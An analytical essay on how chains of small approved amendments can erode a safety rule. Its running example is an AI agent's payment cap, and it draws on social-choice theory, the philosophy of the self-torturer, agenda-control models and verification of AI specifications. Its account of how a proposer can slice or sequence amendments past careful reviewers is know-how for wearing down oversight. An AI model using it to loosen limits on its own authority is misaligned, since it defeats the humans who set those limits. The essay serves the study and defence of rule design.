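# How Many Minor Amendments Can Add Up to the Loss of a Safety Rule

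## What it means for a rule to be weakened by small amendments

Organisations change their safety rules after adopting them. A company raises a spending limit, or a regulator allows a longer interval between inspections, and usually somebody reviews and approves the change. A rule can lose most of its force this way without anyone approving the loss, because each reviewer sees only one small change.

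Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, pay its invoices. A rule caps the transfers the agent can make without a person's approval at $1,000 each. The board decides on major changes to the rule, but a single manager can approve a minor amendment, which is one that raises the cap by 10% or less. If managers approve a 10% increase every month, the cap after *n* amendments is $1,000 × 1.1ⁿ. After two years, or 24 amendments, it is about $9,850.

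| Amendments so far | Cap | Added by the latest amendment | Rise over the previous cap | Rise over $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,100 | $100 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | $1,210 | $110 | 10% | 21% |
| 8 | $2,144 | $195 | 10% | 114% |
| 12 | $3,138 | $285 | 10% | 214% |
| 24 | $9,850 | $895 | 10% | 885% |

The board would have had to vote on a single increase from $1,000 to $9,850, but it never received such a proposal. The last increase alone is nearly as large as the original cap, yet it still counts as minor.

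An *amendment* is a deliberate, approved change to the text or parameters of a rule, so the company has made 24 of them. The *relaxation* is the part of an amendment that permits something the rule used to forbid or drops something it used to require. If the fifth amendment raises the cap from $1,464 to $1,611 and also requires the agent to log every transfer, only the higher cap is a relaxation. The logging requirement is a tightening, which may make the amendment look balanced. The *baseline* is the version of the rule against which people judge later versions, usually the one they first agreed on, which here is the $1,000 cap.

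A *step test* compares an amended rule only with the version just before it. The company's 10% criterion is a step test, and all 24 amendments pass it. A *baseline test* compares the amended rule with the baseline. Under a baseline test with the same 10% limit, the first amendment would have passed and the second, at $1,210, would have failed.

$9,850 may still be the right cap. The agent may have paid invoices for two years without a mistake, the business may have grown, or the original $1,000 may have been a cautious guess. Inflation would justify a much smaller increase (at 3% a year, $1,061 after two years is worth what $1,000 was at the start), but a good record might justify a large one. The procedure, however, never requires anyone to give reasons for $9,850 itself, as opposed to reasons for another 10%. A justified revision and an erosion of the rule can produce the same 24 figures,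 so a reader can't tell from the figures alone which one occurred.

### Four ways for a rule to lose its force

People speak of "erosion" in at least four situations, which call for different remedies.

The most familiar way is deliberate slicing. Someone at the company wants a cap of about $10,000 from the start, expects the board to refuse it, and so asks for 10% at a time. This is usually called "salami tactics", and bargaining theorists have since modelled it formally. The phrase comes from post-war Hungary, where Mátyás Rákosi led the Communist Party to power although it had won only 17% of the vote in 1945. In *How we took over Hungary*, a lecture to a party course, Rákosi (1952) recalled that the party opened with "modest claims" wherever it could, so that its opponents would not join forces, and increased its demands afterwards. It asked first for government control of the banks and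 later for the nationalisation of the largest ones. Industry passed to the state in four or five phases over several years. The party also hid where these steps were leading. In 1945 its leaders discussed a dictatorship of the proletariat only at party meetings, because open talk of it would have alarmed their coalition partners. They made an exception to this gradual approach for the State Security Authority, which they claimed in full from the first day.

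It is doubtful that Rákosi coined the phrase. In the English translation of his lecture, he recalls forcing the rival Smallholders' Party to expel its members a few at a time and says, "This work we called 'Salami Tactics'". The Hungarian text on the Marxists Internet Archive has *nevezték akkor*, roughly "they called it at the time", without specifying who "they" were. The image was certainly older than the lecture. Popik's *Salami Tactics* reproduces an Oxford English Dictionary quotation from Time magazine of 9 June 1947, which reported talk in Budapest that "Rakosi has eaten the last of the salami". American press reports of the lecture then applied the phrase to growing demands as well as to expulsions. In Time's 1952 version, the tactic meant "demanding a little more each day, like cutting up a salami".

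Amendments can also accumulate without anyone intending the end result. One manager raises the cap because a regular supplier's invoice came to $1,050, another raises it because requests pile up at the end of the month, and eventually the cap is ten times what it was. Even the Hungarian case may have been partly unplanned. The historian Mark Mazower (1998) discusses it in *Dark Continent*. A teaching site reprints the passage as *Did Salami Tactics Really Happen?* and summarises his argument that commentators imposed the idea of salami tactics in hindsight on events that were much more muddled and opportunistic. Rákosi's own testimony does not quite refute this, since a victorious leader instructing party members had an obvious motive to present improvisation as strategy.

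The company's amendment log would look much the same whether or not anyone meant to weaken the rule. A baseline test doesn't require a finding about anyone's motives, so it can catch cases that a safeguard that depends on finding a schemer would miss. But the rule is harder to defend against someone who is trying to weaken it, because a person who knows that the threshold is 10% can ask for exactly 10% every time and look for changes that the threshold doesn't count.

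The cumulative effect of small amendments is easier to overlook when a rule's reviewers are replaced over time. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a "shifting baseline syndrome" among his colleagues. Each generation of scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as the natural level and measured decline from there, so a very large loss over several generations looked like a series of moderate ones. Most modern stock assessments allow for this by using historical catches or by estimating how far fishing had already depleted the stock when good data began. The same thing could happen at the company if one reviewer served for the first 12 amendments and a successor for the other 12. The first would see the cap go from $1,000 to $3,138, and the second would see it go from $3,138 to $9,850. If each relied only on memory for a baseline, both would see the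 cap roughly triple and miss the nearly tenfold increase.

In *policy drift*, a rule loses effect because the world changes while its text stays the same. Suppose the agent made five transfers a day when the company adopted the cap of $1,000 per transfer, and a faster successor makes 5,000 a day. Under the same cap, the most that could leave the company in a day without a person looking has gone from $5,000 to $5 million. A step test won't detect this, and neither will a baseline test that compares only the wording, because the text hasn't changed. Policy drift has occurred in regulated industries. Changes in the world can also make a rule stricter, as inflation does to any cap in fixed dollars, and then an amendment that looks like a relaxation may only restore what the rule originally allowed.

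Lastly, everyday practice may depart from a rule that nobody has changed. The employee who must approve transfers above $1,000 receives 200 requests a day and starts approving them without opening them. Sociologists call this "normalization of deviance" when it becomes routine. Detecting it requires observing what staff do, because the text of the rule stays the same. It can still lead to a formal amendment. Once approvals have become a formality, a manager can propose a higher cap to bring the rule into line with practice, and the proposal will seem like a routine update.

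### Few words, large effects

The cap in the example so far is a number, so the size of any change to it is obvious. Most safety rules consist largely of words, and the length of an edit is a poor guide to how much it relaxes the rule. If the company's rule requires "prior approval" for large transfers, deleting "prior" allows staff to send the money first and get approval afterward.

In a post titled *Rifle Shots*, the law professor J.B. Ruhl (2017) asked how much one could change American environmental law by deleting, inserting or replacing just 25 words in federal statutes. Ruhl began with the Endangered Species Act, which forbids people to "take" protected animals and defines "take" by a list of verbs that includes "harass" and "harm". Ruhl attributed much, if not most, of the Act's effect on land use to those two verbs. Without them, the prohibition would still cover hunting and shooting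 but not injuring animals indirectly by altering their habitat. A separate section bars federal agencies from actions that "jeopardize" a species, and inserting "substantially" before that verb would remove much of the bar's practical effect. In Ruhl's assessment, these three edits would vastly reduce the Act's regulatory impact.

Ruhl reworked five statutes in the exercise and had four words left to use. One edit put "purposeful" in front of the activities that the Migratory Bird Treaty Act prohibits, which would exempt accidental deaths such as those at wind turbines. Another added "excluding carbon dioxide" to the Clean Air Act's definition of an air pollutant. An edit of the same length, "including carbon dioxide," would make the statute stricter. Ruhl's explanation was that Congress had legislated so little in this field for 25 years that courts and agencies had built elaborate interpretations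 on single words, so removing a word also removes the interpretations that depend on it.

Each of these edits has its full effect on its own, so they are not cases of accumulation. Ruhl granted that any specialist would spot them, and worried more about subtler edits deep inside a larger bill. But they do show that when a procedure classifies amendments as minor or major by how much text they change, even the largest relaxations can pass as minor.

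In July 2026 the Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service partly achieved the effect of Ruhl's first edit without amending the statute. They announced in the Federal Register, in *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026), that they were withdrawing their regulations defining "harm". Since 1975 those regulations had counted serious damage to habitat as harm, and a 1981 revision made clear that the damage must actually kill or injure wildlife. The verb "harm" stays in the Act, but the agencies now read it to cover only acts aimed at particular animals. Comparing the Act's text before and after would not reveal the change. The company could do the same by leaving the cap at $1,000 and redefining "transfer" to exclude payments to existing suppliers.

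The same episode shows that people can disagree about the baseline. The withdrawal is a large relaxation of the 1981 definition, but the agencies measure it against the statute. In their account, "take" had always meant killing or capturing an animal, the 1975 definition "dramatically expanded" that meaning, and the 1981 revision narrowed it only slightly. They therefore see the real departure from the rule as one that made it stricter, half a century ago. However, the Supreme Court upheld the definition in 1995, and the reading the agencies now adopt comes from the dissent in that case. They reply that the Court found the definition to be a reasonable reading, not the best one, and that in 2024 it stopped deferring to agencies' reasonable readings. They also accept that landowners and others may have relied on the old definition, but say this does not outweigh the case for withdrawing it.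 Opponents had already brought three lawsuits by 17 July, according to the National Law Review's *Habitat Modification is No Longer Prohibited "Take" Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026). "The version first agreed" is a sensible default baseline, but it does not settle the question when the parties dispute what that version meant.

### Rules that a machine enforces

Making a rule precise enough for a machine to check reduces that kind of ambiguity, but it does not reduce the problem of small amendments. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed a family of AI designs with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *specification*, meaning a safety rule written precisely enough for a machine to check whether a system obeys it, defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces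 a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Suppose the specification is the company's cap, and the 24 amendments raise it from $1,000 to $9,850. The verifier will certify agents against the new cap as rigorously as it did against the old one. Every agent that met the old specification also meets the new one, because the new one allows every transfer that the old one allowed. But an agent that sends $9,000 without asking anyone, which would have failed the old specification, can now be certified too. The new proof is correct, but it guarantees less than the earlier one did. Dalrymple and colleagues hold that "collective deliberation" should ideally determine the risk criteria that a specification encodes, but deliberation over the first version does not carry over to the twenty-fourth amendment. A verifier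 that receives only the system, the world model and the current specification performs neither a step test nor a baseline test, so any comparison with an earlier version has to be made separately.

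## Why approving every step does not amount to approving the result

If each reviewer at the invoice company lets small losses pass, the company's rule can end up in a state that everyone there would have refused, even if nobody schemes or makes a mistake.

### Thresholds and intransitive indifference

Preference theorists had generally assumed that indifference is transitive, meaning that anyone indifferent between x and y, and between y and z, is also indifferent between x and z. In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce (1956) dropped this assumption because people cannot tell very similar things apart. His counterexample is a row of 401 cups of coffee. The first contains one cube of sugar and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last contains five cubes. Someone who likes one cube cannot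 taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so is indifferent between them, but prefers the first cup to the last.

Luce called the resulting structure a semiorder. In its simplest form, every option x has a value u(x), and there is a fixed threshold ε > 0. Option x is better than y if u(x) − u(y) > ε, and the person is indifferent if the two values differ by ε or less. "Better than" is transitive, because two gaps larger than ε add up to a gap larger than ε, but "no worse than" is not. A new version y of a rule is no worse than the old version x if u(x) − u(y) ≤ ε. If each of *n* amendments lowers the value by δ ≤ ε, every version is no worse than the one before it, but the last version is worse than the first once *n*δ > ε.

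Suppose the company also requires a person to check every payment the agent makes. Each amendment saves staff time by lowering the share of payments checked by two percentage points, and three people must agree to it. Twenty amendments take the share from 100% to 60%.

| Who must agree | Objects to a loss of more than | Loss at each step | First version they would reject against the baseline | Total loss |
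|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 3 points | 2 points | 96% (2nd amendment) | 40 points |
| Finance director | 5 points | 2 points | 94% (3rd amendment) | 40 points |
| Insurer | 10 points | 2 points | 88% (6th amendment) | 40 points |

All three accept each of the 20 steps but would reject the combined loss. A stricter auditor who objected to any loss above one point would stop this series, but not a series of one-point cuts.

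In the coffee example, the threshold exists because people can't taste small differences. The auditor can see that 96% is lower than 98%, but lets the cut pass because objecting takes time and strains goodwill. (Whether people also fail to notice gradual change is a question for experiments.) If the auditor writes "two points worse, not worth a dispute", somebody can add up the losses later, which they can't do if the auditor writes "no worse".

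A step test would be safe if reviewers assigned a value to every gain and loss, however small. The changes in value between successive versions add up to the change between the first version and the last, so if no step lowers the value, the whole series cannot lower it either. The step test fails here when reviewers round small losses down to zero. They then decide on whatever is left, such as the $5,000 a year that each cut saves. Their preferences become circular, because they prefer 98% to 100%, 96% to 98% and so on down to 60%, but also prefer 100% to 60%.

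### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) built a thought experiment around such a circle in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*. In Quinn's description, which White (2017) reproduces, a man agrees to wear a medical device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. At the start of each week he may try different settings and compare them, after which the dial goes back to where it was. He can then either stay at that setting or advance by one and receive $10,000. He can never permanently lower the setting.

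At setting 0, he reasons that setting 1 feels the same and pays $10,000, so he advances. The same reasoning applies at every later setting. At 1,000, he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would gladly return all the money to go back to 0.

He knows where the dial leads, because he can try the highest settings in the first week. He can also compare his current setting with 0 every week as a baseline test. This test helps only if he has already decided how much pain is too much, because by the time the comparison alarms him he can no longer go back. A company is usually better placed because it can restore an old rule, though this becomes hard once it has dismissed the staff who used to check the payments.

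Quinn argues that the man should choose an acceptable stopping point in advance and keep to it. He could find one by comparing widely spaced settings, such as 0, 50 and 100, whose differences he can feel. Suppose he chooses 150, which earns him $1.5 million. When he gets there, setting 151 will feel the same as 150 and pay another $10,000, so keeping to his plan means turning down an option he prefers. That is irrational under the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which Quinn thought should be revised.

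A company can set a limit when it adopts a safety rule, for example that staff will always check at least 90% of payments. Someone reviewing amendments must then refuse a cut from 90% to 88%, even without being able to show that 90% is safe and 88% is not. The proposer can fairly call the 90% limit arbitrary, but an 88% limit would be arbitrary too, so this is no reason to lower it.

Michael Bratman defended advance plans by arguing that someone who abandons a plan to stop at setting 25 should expect to slide all the way to 1,000 and regret it. In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), Tenenbaum and Raffman object that holding to the plan is too rigid. They see no reason why a rational person would slide rather than stop at 26. If 26 is acceptable and pays more, it is hard to say what was irrational about going there.

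Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution concerns what they call vague projects, which have no definite point at which a person completes or ruins them. Someone writing a book has to work on enough afternoons, but no particular afternoon is necessary, and reading one more newspaper article never prevents the book from being written. They argue that rationality requires something of the whole series of choices, in this case that the person end up with enough money and without too much pain. At any single moment, it permits but does not require the person to serve the project, even when another option looks better at that moment. A series of choices can therefore be irrational even though no single choice in it is.

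A reviewer may therefore refuse an amendment that would be fine on its own, and may be right to approve the same amendment in other circumstances. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine Barry, who has mild back pain and is offered $100,000 for a single injection that will make it imperceptibly worse. Barry should take the money, since he does not face a series of injections. Likewise, a single cut from 100% to 98% may be sensible, but whether the next cut is sensible depends on what came before it, so the reviewer needs a record of earlier changes. In another of their variants, an amnesiac self-torturer forgets each earlier stage, blames the pain on an accident and expects no further offers. He seems rational at every stage and ends in the same agony. A reviewer who applies only a step test is in much the same position.

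However, being permitted to stop does not oblige anyone to stop. A single person who continues to the end has violated the requirement on the series as a whole, but on a committee whose members change, each member can leave the refusal to a successor until no acceptable stopping point remains. Tenenbaum and Raffman may be right about what a rational person must do, but an organisation has good reason to prefer Quinn's arbitrary line.

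Some philosophers deny that there is a puzzle. If the total pain outweighs the total money, then the average increment of pain outweighs the average $10,000 payment, so at least one step was a bad trade, whether or not the man could feel it. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggested that he might detect the difference over many trials, for example by calling one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer with a smoker for whom every cigarette brings the same pleasure and the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. On the orthodox theory, the smoker must either accept every cigarette or refuse even the first, but smoking a few and then quitting seems perfectly reasonable.

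The averaging argument is sound if one scale can measure all the gains and losses. An organisation can try to measure differences that a person cannot feel, but small differences take a lot of data to detect. Distinguishing 3.7% from 4% with conventional statistical reliability (5% significance and 80% power) takes about 64,000 trials of each setting, while distinguishing 3.7% from 6.7% takes fewer than 900. If the percentages were rates of wrong payments, the company might never collect enough evidence to judge one amendment, but it could judge ten together by comparing the result with the baseline.

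Luke Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, makes a different objection. In the sorites paradox, removing one grain never turns a heap into a non-heap, so it seems to follow that a single grain is a heap. Elson argues that vague projects cannot justify a radical revision of rational choice theory if they merely produce instances of this paradox, and that Tenenbaum and Raffman fail to show that the self-torturer's case is not such an instance. The dispute matters more to decision theory than to the reviewer, because on either view nobody should rely 1,000 times on the premise that one more step cannot make the difference.

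### Small decisions by many people

The self-torturer at least makes all the choices himself and suffers all the consequences. In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn described what happens when many people each decide a small part of a question, and called it "the tyranny of small decisions". His example was Ithaca, New York, which lost its passenger trains, the only reliable way in and out of town in bad weather. On ordinary days travellers chose to drive, fly or take the bus, so the railway earned too little and withdrew the service. Each traveller decided only how to make one journey, and nobody asked them whether they wanted the town to keep its trains or what they would pay to keep them.

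This would have happened even if each decision-maker had measured exactly, because each traveller's ticket also helped to preserve the service for everyone else, a benefit no traveller had reason to count. The same can happen when several departments amend different clauses of a rule. Suppose the finance department raises the company's cap, procurement exempts existing suppliers from checks, and the IT department reviews the payment log monthly instead of daily. Each department can correctly say that the other safeguards are still in place if it considers them as they were before the amendments. Once all three changes are made, a wrong payment to an existing supplier can go unnoticed for a month.

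The ecologist William Odum applied Kahn's idea to the environment in 1982. About half the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared between 1950 and 1970. No one had planned or voted for that loss, which happened because owners and local authorities converted hundreds of small tracts one at a time. Odum described similar damage to the Florida Everglades from adding one more well, one more drainage canal and one more housing development. He thought planners and politicians should remedy the problem by considering the whole system.

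Neither example proves that the outcome was wrong. If someone had asked the people of Ithaca whether to keep the trains, they might have declined to pay for them. Kahn objected that the small decisions settled that question without anyone considering it.

### Whether one step leads to the next

In Quinn's story, a new offer arrives every week because Quinn stipulates it. Someone who opposes a real amendment because of where it might lead has to explain why further amendments would follow. Such opposition is a slippery-slope argument, which logic textbooks usually list as a fallacy. Critics point out that people can approve a sound first step and refuse an unsound second one. They add that a long chain of likely steps may be unlikely as a whole. If each of 24 amendments has a 90% chance of following the one before, the chance of all 24 happening is about 8%. If the argument worked without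 further evidence, it would work against every change, including good ones.

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) accepted much of this and tried to supply what was missing. He calls it a slippery slope whenever decision A, which you might like, materially raises the probability that *other people* will bring about decision B, which you oppose. B doesn't have to follow logically or inevitably, but there must be a mechanism by which A makes B more likely, and Volokh describes several.

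| Mechanism | How the first decision makes the second likelier | What it might look like at the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| Lower costs | The first decision makes the second cheaper to carry out | The company builds software to release 2% of payments unchecked, and can release 40% with the same software |
| Altered attitudes | People take the first decision as evidence that its principle is sound | Staff assume that the agent is reliable because the board exempted some payments |
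| Small-change tolerance | People give each small change little attention | Reviewers save their scrutiny for larger proposals |
| Political power | The first decision changes who has influence | The team that runs the agent grows and the team that checks payments shrinks |
| Political momentum | A victory makes its supporters look stronger | Managers who lost the first vote do not contest the second |

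In Volokh's account, slippery slopes are unlikely among people who are fully rational, have unlimited time and have "single-peaked" preferences, meaning that each has one favourite policy and likes others less the further they are from it. If such people oppose B today, they will oppose it tomorrow whether or not A passes. Real preferences can have more than one peak. A manager might want staff to check every payment but think that partial checking gives false assurance and is worse than none. Once the company adopts partial checking, this manager becomes a vote for abolishing the checks. (Majority votes can also go round in circles when every voter's preferences are consistent.)

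A slippery slope can happen even when nobody changes their mind. In Volokh's example of a shift in political power, half the public owns guns and opposes a handgun ban by 80% to 20%, while the other half supports it by 75% to 25%. The ban fails, with 52.5% against it. A law that makes it harder to buy a first gun then gradually reduces gun owners to 40% of the public. Opinion within each group stays the same, but total opposition to the ban falls to 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 25% = 47%, so the ban can pass.

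Small-change tolerance is the mechanism closest to Luce's threshold. Volokh gives the example of a proposed ban on .50-calibre rifles, which few people own. Most voters would not study it because they would rather spend their limited time on larger questions. Journalists prefer novelty and seldom report the sixth or seventh step of a series. People who have not examined a small change tend to defer to institutions they usually trust, and those who object risk looking like extremists. Legislators also give way on small points to get something they want more. Changes with influential backers or committed supporters therefore benefit most from this tolerance. At the company, these are likely to be the amendments that its managers already favour.

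Volokh also recognised that several small steps can be harder to take than one large one. If some people oppose every tax increase, raising a rate from 20% to 40% at once may be easier than winning ten fights over two points each. Volokh does not treat every mechanism as plausible in every case. Of six ways gun registration might lead to confiscation, Volokh found only two fairly plausible: registration would tell the police which houses to search, and it might give them the legal grounds to do so.

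Critics say that people who can stop now can also stop later, but Volokh replies that they may still be able to stop and no longer want to. Whether that is a loss depends on whether they learned from experience that the relaxation is harmless or only got used to it. In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, Rizzo and Whitman (2003) observe that decisions in law and public policy usually need a justification, so a slippery slope consists of arguments as well as actions. A reviewer can ask whether the reason for one amendment would serve equally well for the next. "It is only two points below the present level" could be used to justify every cut down to zero, whereas "Staff found no errors in last year's payments under $50" justifies exempting only those payments.

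Fear of a slippery slope can lead people to reject a good first step because they don't trust others to refuse the second. Volokh calls this problem the "slippery slope inefficiency." A secure limit can reduce it. Volokh suggests that a constitutional right can make people readier to accept small burdens on it, because they know the courts will block larger ones. Similarly, an auditor who is sure that the share of payments checked will never fall below 90% can more easily agree to 98%.

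A harmless-looking step is therefore a reason to expect a bad total only when four conditions hold. First, reviewers ignore losses below some size or count only the losses that fall on them. Second, the amendments mostly relax the rule, since tightenings would offset some of the loss. Third, something keeps the proposals coming, such as one of Volokh's mechanisms or constant pressure to cut costs. Fourth, nobody with the power to refuse applies a baseline test.

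We can establish by logic alone that a step test can fail, but not how often organisations meet all these conditions. Volokh called for historical case studies and warned that it is often hard to know whether the first step caused the last. One suggested case was the peacetime income tax in the United States, whose top rate was 2% in the 1890s and 91% in the 1950s, and has since fallen to 37%. The small initial tax may have made the high rates of the 1950s possible, or wars and new spending might have produced them anyway.

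## Models of a proposer who weakens a rule on purpose

So far, the invoice company's rule has lost its force because reviewers let small losses pass. Suppose instead that the reviewers notice every loss and vote accordingly, but the person who chooses which amendments they vote on wants a weaker rule. Political economists have studied this situation since the 1970s, and in many of their models such a person can harm even careful voters, although nothing passes without the voters' consent.

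### Majorities that go in circles

Three directors vote on the company's payment rule. A chair, who has no vote, decides which versions they vote on. Each version combines several settings, such as the cap, the share of payments checked and the list of exempt suppliers, so the directors can reasonably rank the versions very differently. The rankings below come from an example in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023).

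| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Original | C | B | A |
| Director 2 | B | A | Original | C |
| Director 3 | A | Original | C | B |
| Chair | C | B | A | Original |

The chair proposes A, then B, then C, each time against the version in force.

| Amendment | Vote | Directors in favour | The new version in a vote against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original to A | Passes 2–1 | 2 and 3 | Wins 2–1 |
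| A to B | Passes 2–1 | 1 and 2 | Loses 1–2 |
| B to C | Passes 2–1 | 1 and 3 | Loses 0–3 |

Every director is on the winning side twice and still ends with a rule they like less than the original. Nobody has made a mistake, and each director's preferences are consistent. The majority's preferences are circular because a different pair of directors forms the majority each time. A motion to restore the original would now pass unanimously, but only the chair can put motions to the vote.

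Such circles are normal when a rule has two or more settings, as McKelvey (1976) proved in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*. He assumed that each voter has a favourite combination of settings and wants the rule as close to it as possible. Unless the voters' favourites balance around a single point, a chain of majority votes can lead from any version of the rule to any other.

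A map with one setting on each axis shows why. Put the favourites of directors 1, 2 and 3 at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), and start the rule at (3, 3). The mirror image of (3, 3) across the line joining the first two favourites is (3, −3), which is exactly as far from each of them as (3, 3) is. A proposal just short of (3, −3) is therefore slightly closer to both, and wins 2–1. Mirroring again across the line between the favourites of directors 1 and 3 takes the rule to about (−3, −3), and mirroring across the line between those of directors 2 and 3 takes it to about (13, 13). Repeating the three steps takes it to about (23, 23). A chair who wanted (15, 15) all along can now propose it, and all three directors would vote for it because it is closer to their favourites than (23, 23). But (15, 15) is 21.2 units from director 1's favourite and 15.8 from each of the other two, compared with 4.2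 and 7.6 for the original rule.

McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to almost any continuous preferences, provided no two voters have the same preferences even locally. The chain can still end at a point that everyone likes less than the start.

The theorem does not apply to a rule with a single number. Suppose the directors vote only on the cap, their favourite caps are $1,000, $2,000 and $6,000, and each prefers caps closer to their own favourite. A chair who wants $10,000 can move the cap from $1,000 to just under $3,000, which the middle director slightly prefers to $1,000. No higher cap can then win, because the middle director and the one who favours $1,000 would both vote against it. The 24 increases of 10% in the company's cap therefore need another explanation, such as reviewers who overlook small losses.

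### Voters who look ahead

McKelvey's voters consider only the proposal in front of them. A director who foresaw C might have voted against A. Most of the research on such foresight assumed that the chair had to fix the whole list of proposals in advance, and for decades it seemed that foresight would restrain the chair considerably. Ali and colleagues let the chair choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote. In their model, only the chair can make proposals, and the chair cannot make binding promises about later ones. The number of rounds is limited, everyone cares only about the version in force at the end, and everyone correctly predicts what the others will do.

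With three rounds, the chair in the example still gets C. In the last round, the directors compare the proposal with the version in force, so the chair can get A if the original is in force, B if A is, and C if B is. Working backwards, the directors know in the first round that accepting A will lead to C and that refusing it will lead to B, because the chair would then propose A again in the second round and B in the third. Directors 1 and 3 prefer C to B, so they vote for A.

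The directors would all like to keep the original rule, but they never get to choose between it and C. They know that if they refuse C now, directors 2 and 3 will accept A in place of the original in the last round.

Ali and colleagues call a decision "manipulable" if, for every version except the chair's favourite, there is another that both the chair and a majority strictly prefer. They prove that, given enough rounds, the chair can get its favourite version or one very close to it from every starting point if and only if the decision is manipulable. When voters care about distance from a favourite point, as on the map, a rule with three or more settings is almost always manipulable, even if the voters nearly agree with one another and the chair's favourite is far from all of theirs. In the proof, an acceptable proposal lies right next to the version in force, so the chair can keep the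 amendments small. Limiting the size of each amendment would therefore lengthen the process but not stop it.

Anything that can be divided and shared out can also be manipulated. Suppose three departments each have 30 hours a week of an auditor's time, and the chair wants those hours for other work.

| | Department 1 | Department 2 | Department 3 | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
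| First amendment | 0 | 31 | 31 | 28 |
| Second amendment | 1 | 0 | 32 | 57 |
| Third amendment | 2 | 1 | 0 | 87 |

Each amendment gives two departments one more hour and takes everything from the third, so departments that look only one step ahead pass it 2–1. Ali and colleagues show that, for problems of this kind, three rounds are enough even when voters look further ahead, as long as the voting rule requires no more than a two-thirds majority. Five rounds are enough if the rule requires 80%, and ten if it requires 90%.

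A veto can take this power away, because the chair can no longer win the other votes by making the veto holder worse off. Having few settings to vote on can also take it away. With one setting, the chair cannot push the rule past the point where the middle voter objects. With two, the chair cannot always succeed if the chair's favourite lies outside the area between the voters' favourites, as (15, 15) does on the map. The chair can get around this by adding a third setting to the package, even one that everybody regards as settled. Voters might also form a bloc and agree to refuse everything, but Ali and colleagues leave open how well that would work.

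The deadline matters most for an ordinary safety rule, which people can amend indefinitely. Ali and colleagues, drawing on work by Diermeier and Fong (2011) and Anesi and Seidmann (2014), show that without a last round the chair in the example gets only A. Directors 1 and 2 prefer B to A, but once B is in force, the chair can propose C, which would pass. Directors 2 and 3 prefer A to C, so they refuse B. With a deadline, the chair could have proposed B in the last round, when everyone would have known that C could not follow.

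Ali and colleagues think deadlines are common, because people often negotiate over the policy that will apply on a given date. The company, for example, might be deciding which rule will apply when a new payment system starts on 1 January. Ali and colleagues add that a chair without a deadline has reason to invent one, such as by creating a "crisis".

### Refusing a good first step

Refusing B protects directors 2 and 3, but it also prevents a change that a majority wanted. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2012) examined such refusals in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*. In their model, a decision can change who has the power to make the next one.

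In one of their examples, an elite rules an absolute monarchy. Both the elite and the middle class would prefer a constitutional monarchy, but it would give the middle class enough power to introduce full democracy, which the elite likes least. If the elite cares enough about the future, it keeps the absolute monarchy, and both groups miss a change that would have benefited them. An elite that cared mainly about the present might move to a constitutional monarchy and accept full democracy later.

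The same thing could happen at the invoice company. Suppose auditors hold a majority on the committee that controls the payment rule, and staff now check every payment. The auditors and the operations managers agree that exempting a few long-standing suppliers would be an improvement. But running the exemption list would bring more operations managers onto the committee, and they would then vote to end all the checks. The auditors therefore refuse an exemption they have no objection to in itself, and they seem obstinate to anyone who looks only at the amendment.

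Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin describe an arrangement as stable when the people with the power to change it do not prefer any other arrangement that would last. In their example, the elite would choose a constitutional monarchy at once if it could be made permanent, but they keep the absolute monarchy because the constitutional one would not last. This formalizes Volokh's point about secure limits.

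Voters with foresight can therefore stop a slide, but often by giving up useful reforms. This works only if preferences do not go in circles, which Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin assume, and if voters can predict several amendments ahead. A committee that knows only that some amendments lead to bad ones must risk either rejecting useful amendments or accepting harmful ones.

### Concessions that weaken the defender

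In the voting models, people who might object have a formal vote. Often, though, a proposer acts without one, and someone else must decide whether the change is worth a fight. Schelling (1966) suggested in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, that a child must have invented salami tactics. A child told not to go into the water sits on the bank with bare feet in it, then stands up, then wades without going any deeper, and then goes a little deeper. The parent never sees a clear violation, and before long the child is swimming out of sight.

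Schelling's underlying concern was whether threats are believable. "Many territories are just not worth a war", so a threat to fight over one of them may sound like a bluff, and it becomes less believable as the slice at stake gets smaller.

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, uses a model of two states that share a territory to explain why a defender gives up each slice even when it knows more will follow. In every period the challenger sets a new border, and the defender either accepts it or goes to war. War harms both states, and the winner takes all the territory. The challenger's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held before its latest grab, because it has not yet had time to turn the new land into military strength. Territory given up now therefore weakens the defender in the next period.

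The defender can always yield once and fight in the next period instead. Let *c* be the defender's cost of war, measured in units of what the whole territory yields in one period, and let δ be the weight it gives to the next period relative to the present one. Postponing the war by one period saves it *c*(1 − δ). If the challenger's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, losing a slice of size *s* costs the defender *s*/(1 − δ) over time. It will therefore accept any slice up to

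*s* = *c*(1 − δ)².

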